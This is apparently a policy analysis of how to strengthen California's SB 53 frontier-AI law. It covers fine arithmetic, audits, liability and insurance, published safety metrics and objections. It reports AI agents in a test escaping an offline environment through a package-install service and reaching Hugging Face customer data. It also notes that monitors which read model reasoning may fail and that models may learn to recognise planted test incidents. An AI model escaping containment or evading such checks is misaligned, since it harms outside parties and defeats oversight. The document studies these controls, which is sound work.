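The old wording lets the Attorney General sue for up to $1 million per violation. Under the new wording, the regulator assigns auditors to test each developer's controls at least twice a year, without notice. A developer that fails owes 0.02% of its annual revenue for each day the fault lasted, up to 3%.

In this hypothetical example, a developer has $40 billion in annual revenue, and real compliance costs it $100 million a year more than paper compliance. Of that, $80 million is for monitoring, which is 20% of an assumed $400 million spent on computing, and $20 million is for staff and delays. The developer commits one 60-day violation a year, pays the full fine if punished, and cares only about money. As in the earlier inequality, the chance of punishment includes the regulator's chance of proving the fault.

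| Chance of punishment | Fine capped at $1 million | Daily fine for 60 days ($480 million) | Fine of 3% of revenue ($1.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $4.8 million | $12 million |
| 5% | $50,000 | $24 million | $60 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $48 million | $120 million |
| 25% | $250,000 | $120 million | $300 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $240 million | $600 million |

Paper compliance is cheaper wherever the expected penalty is below $100 million. Under the capped fine, it is cheaper in every row, and would be even if punishment were certain. Real compliance becomes cheaper under the 3% fine once the chance of punishment passes about 8%, and under the daily fine once it passes about 21%.

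Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company of this size the cut made little difference, because even a $10 million fine that was certain to be imposed would be only a tenth of what it saves. Counting each day as a separate violation would help more, but 60 days at $1 million each would total only $60 million.

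These results depend heavily on the regulator's willingness to impose the full fine. If it usually settles for a tenth of the 3% maximum, the expected penalty reaches $100 million only when the chance of punishment is about 83%. An advantage of the daily fine is that a fault fixed in a day costs the company $8 million, which a regulator could plausibly impose. The arithmetic also leaves out court orders, lost customers and embarrassment, which may matter more to a developer than a fine.

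### What an outsider could verify

The public can now check that a framework exists and compare it with the reports that accompany new models. The 35-second figure for the halt comes from OpenAI itself. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could find out much more, although each test has a limit.

| Control | Test an auditor could run | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Release lock | Try to load a dummy model that has no review | Whether reviewers study the evidence before signing |
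| Alert and halt | Plant a harmless breach at a random hour and time the response | Whether the monitor notices subtler breaches |
| Offline training | Try to reach the internet from inside the training environment | Routes that the auditor has not thought of |
| Automatic log | Compare entries with records from the company that owns the servers | Events that neither system recorded |

Several proposals would give outsiders this kind of access. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests having an independent party assess whether a developer follows its own framework, while noting that reviews could leak confidential information and add costs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that draw on non-public information, with several levels of assurance. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of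 frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to support independent assessments.

California's register of AI auditors must open by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits the law covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the register and the companion law on verification organisations because they would set up a Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. The laws deal with who may audit, so a drafter would still need a clause requiring developers to be audited.

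### People who cannot switch supplier

This wording is new: "A developer must pay for damage its models do to people who are not its customers, whether or not it was careless, and must hold $1 billion of insurance or reserves for that purpose. Public bodies may buy only from developers that passed their latest test."

People who never dealt with an AI developer can be harmed by its accidents, and unlike its customers, they cannot protect themselves by switching to a competitor. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents reached five of Hugging Face's customer datasets, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports, and leaving ChatGPT would not have protected any of those customers. The California Attorney General's Office objects in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.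 Competition between developers does not solve this, because buyers may choose the cheapest or most capable model while strangers bear the risk. Purchasing, insurance and liability are ways to make others act on the strangers' behalf.

Governments can set conditions as customers without regulating the whole industry, but those conditions are as open to paper compliance as any other rule. The US Defense Department required its contractors to meet a federal cybersecurity standard by the end of 2017, but mostly relied on their word that they had. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls. In November 2025 the department began phasing in a certification scheme that uses outside assessors for many contracts.

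Buyers may also use their purchasing power for goals other than safety. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift limits on their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for poor controls. So far, insurers have been cautious about covering AI. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. It also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. The higher figure is less than a third of the damage that counts as a catastrophe under SB 53.

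A drafter could borrow from American nuclear law, which requires the operator of each large reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion if an accident costs more. There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, and insurers have no long accident record to work from, so the first premiums would be guesses.

Liability needs no premium, but it applies only after the harm, and only if the victim can trace the harm to its source. California's suit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 per proven violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted all 80 or so losses of control as violations, the total would be about $400,000. The state also seeks any profits from the alleged violations, which could be worth far more, but a court would first have to decide how much profit comes from an unsafe test. According to Boone, OpenAI replies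 that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified.

European law is moving towards liability without proof of carelessness. A directive covering products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and makes its producer liable for defects. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

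All three measures depend on the interests of a buyer, an insurer or a plaintiff, and none is a good replacement for the duties on conduct. Strict liability with compulsory insurance looks like the most useful addition, because it makes an accident more expensive for the developer even when the developer has met every other clause.

### Measurement

Under the old wording, the state publishes anonymised totals of the incidents that developers report, starting in 2027. Under the new wording, the regulator publishes each year, for each developer, the time from alert to halt in its tests, the share of planted incidents it noticed, the share of real incidents it found before an outsider did, and the share of reviews that delayed or changed a release. The new wording also defines the duty as having failed if, after two years, developers stop fewer than 90% of planted breaches within 30 minutes.

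Unlike planted incidents, the old measure depends on what companies report, and companies do not report everything they know. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to California's investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. An evaluator relying on the public figure would have missed about two-thirds of them. OpenAI's policy lets any employee propose an incident for disclosure, but disagreements go to an internal safety group, so the company still decides what to disclose publicly.

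Developers would object to publishing figures for each company. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed incident report can show attackers where a weakness is. The California Legislature's bill exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risk from public records requests. But timings and percentages reveal much less than a description does, and the regulator could withhold them until the developer has fixed a fault.

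The last of the four figures is the easiest to manipulate. If the regulator rewarded companies whose reviews often changed a release, companies could submit drafts with obvious flaws and then correct them. The regulator should attach no target or penalty to this figure and use it only to check the others.

### Objections to stricter duties

The best argument against writing technical rules into law is probably that they age quickly. In August OpenAI was still extending its monitoring to all tests with tools, and by November it had rebuilt its research systems around offline training. Some of the monitoring depends on reading the reasoning that models write out, which may become less reliable. Under SB 53, legislators have to enact every change.

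A drafter can reduce the problem by requiring results instead of methods. A rule to "notice 90% of planted incidents" will last longer than a rule to "read the model's reasoning". The statute can set out the duty to stop a model quickly and leave the number of seconds to a regulation that officials must reconsider each year. The old number stays in force until they replace it, so the rule does not lapse if they are late. OpenAI recommends setting safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. Planted incidents would also become less useful as models learn to recognise them, so the regulator would have to keep inventing new ones.

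Lack of staff has undermined other rules, including New York City's hiring law and the American rule on hospital prices. A frontier AI rule would need fewer staff because very few companies build such models. Suppose a regulator tests ten developers twice a year, and each test takes five people ten working days. That adds up to 1,000 working days a year, or about five full-time staff. The true figure could be five times higher, but a levy of 0.01% of revenue would raise $4 million a year from a single developer with $40 billion in revenue. Finding the people is harder than paying them, because the developers want the same specialists, and California's register of auditors may not exist until 2029.

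There is little evidence on whether strict rules would drive work abroad. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and complying with it costs developers too little to test whether stricter rules would make them leave. Developers can't easily escape a rule that covers everyone who sells in a market, because leaving would mean giving up its customers. Research that never leads to a sale is easier to move, so the new scope clause covers every model a developer trains, wherever it trains them. Courts might not let a single state apply its law that widely, so a national law would be safer.

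Competition is the more immediate worry, and it is partly a reason for binding rules. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers be required to show adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. But it did not specify the first threshold or what evidence would count, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A common rule would also fail to bind developers in countries that did not adopt it. If those developers are only months behind, the leaders can bear a 20% monitoring cost but might not be able to bear a year's pause.

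The last objection is that compulsory checks may displace judgement, as they probably did in Ontario's operating theatres. The Hugging Face attack lends this some support. The agents got out through an internal service for installing software packages, and staff who had to confirm on a form that the test environment was offline would probably have ticked the box in good faith. Passing a test out of habit is much harder when a red team is trying to get out, so the new clauses rely on tests wherever they can.

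The reviews still need judgement, which a longer form will not supply. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-backed argument of the kind used in aviation, though the company calls that an aspiration. If a law required safety cases, consultants would soon sell them, so having one would not show that the developer had exercised judgement. To check for that, an auditor could interview the two people who signed a review, without their managers present, and ask what result would have made them refuse.
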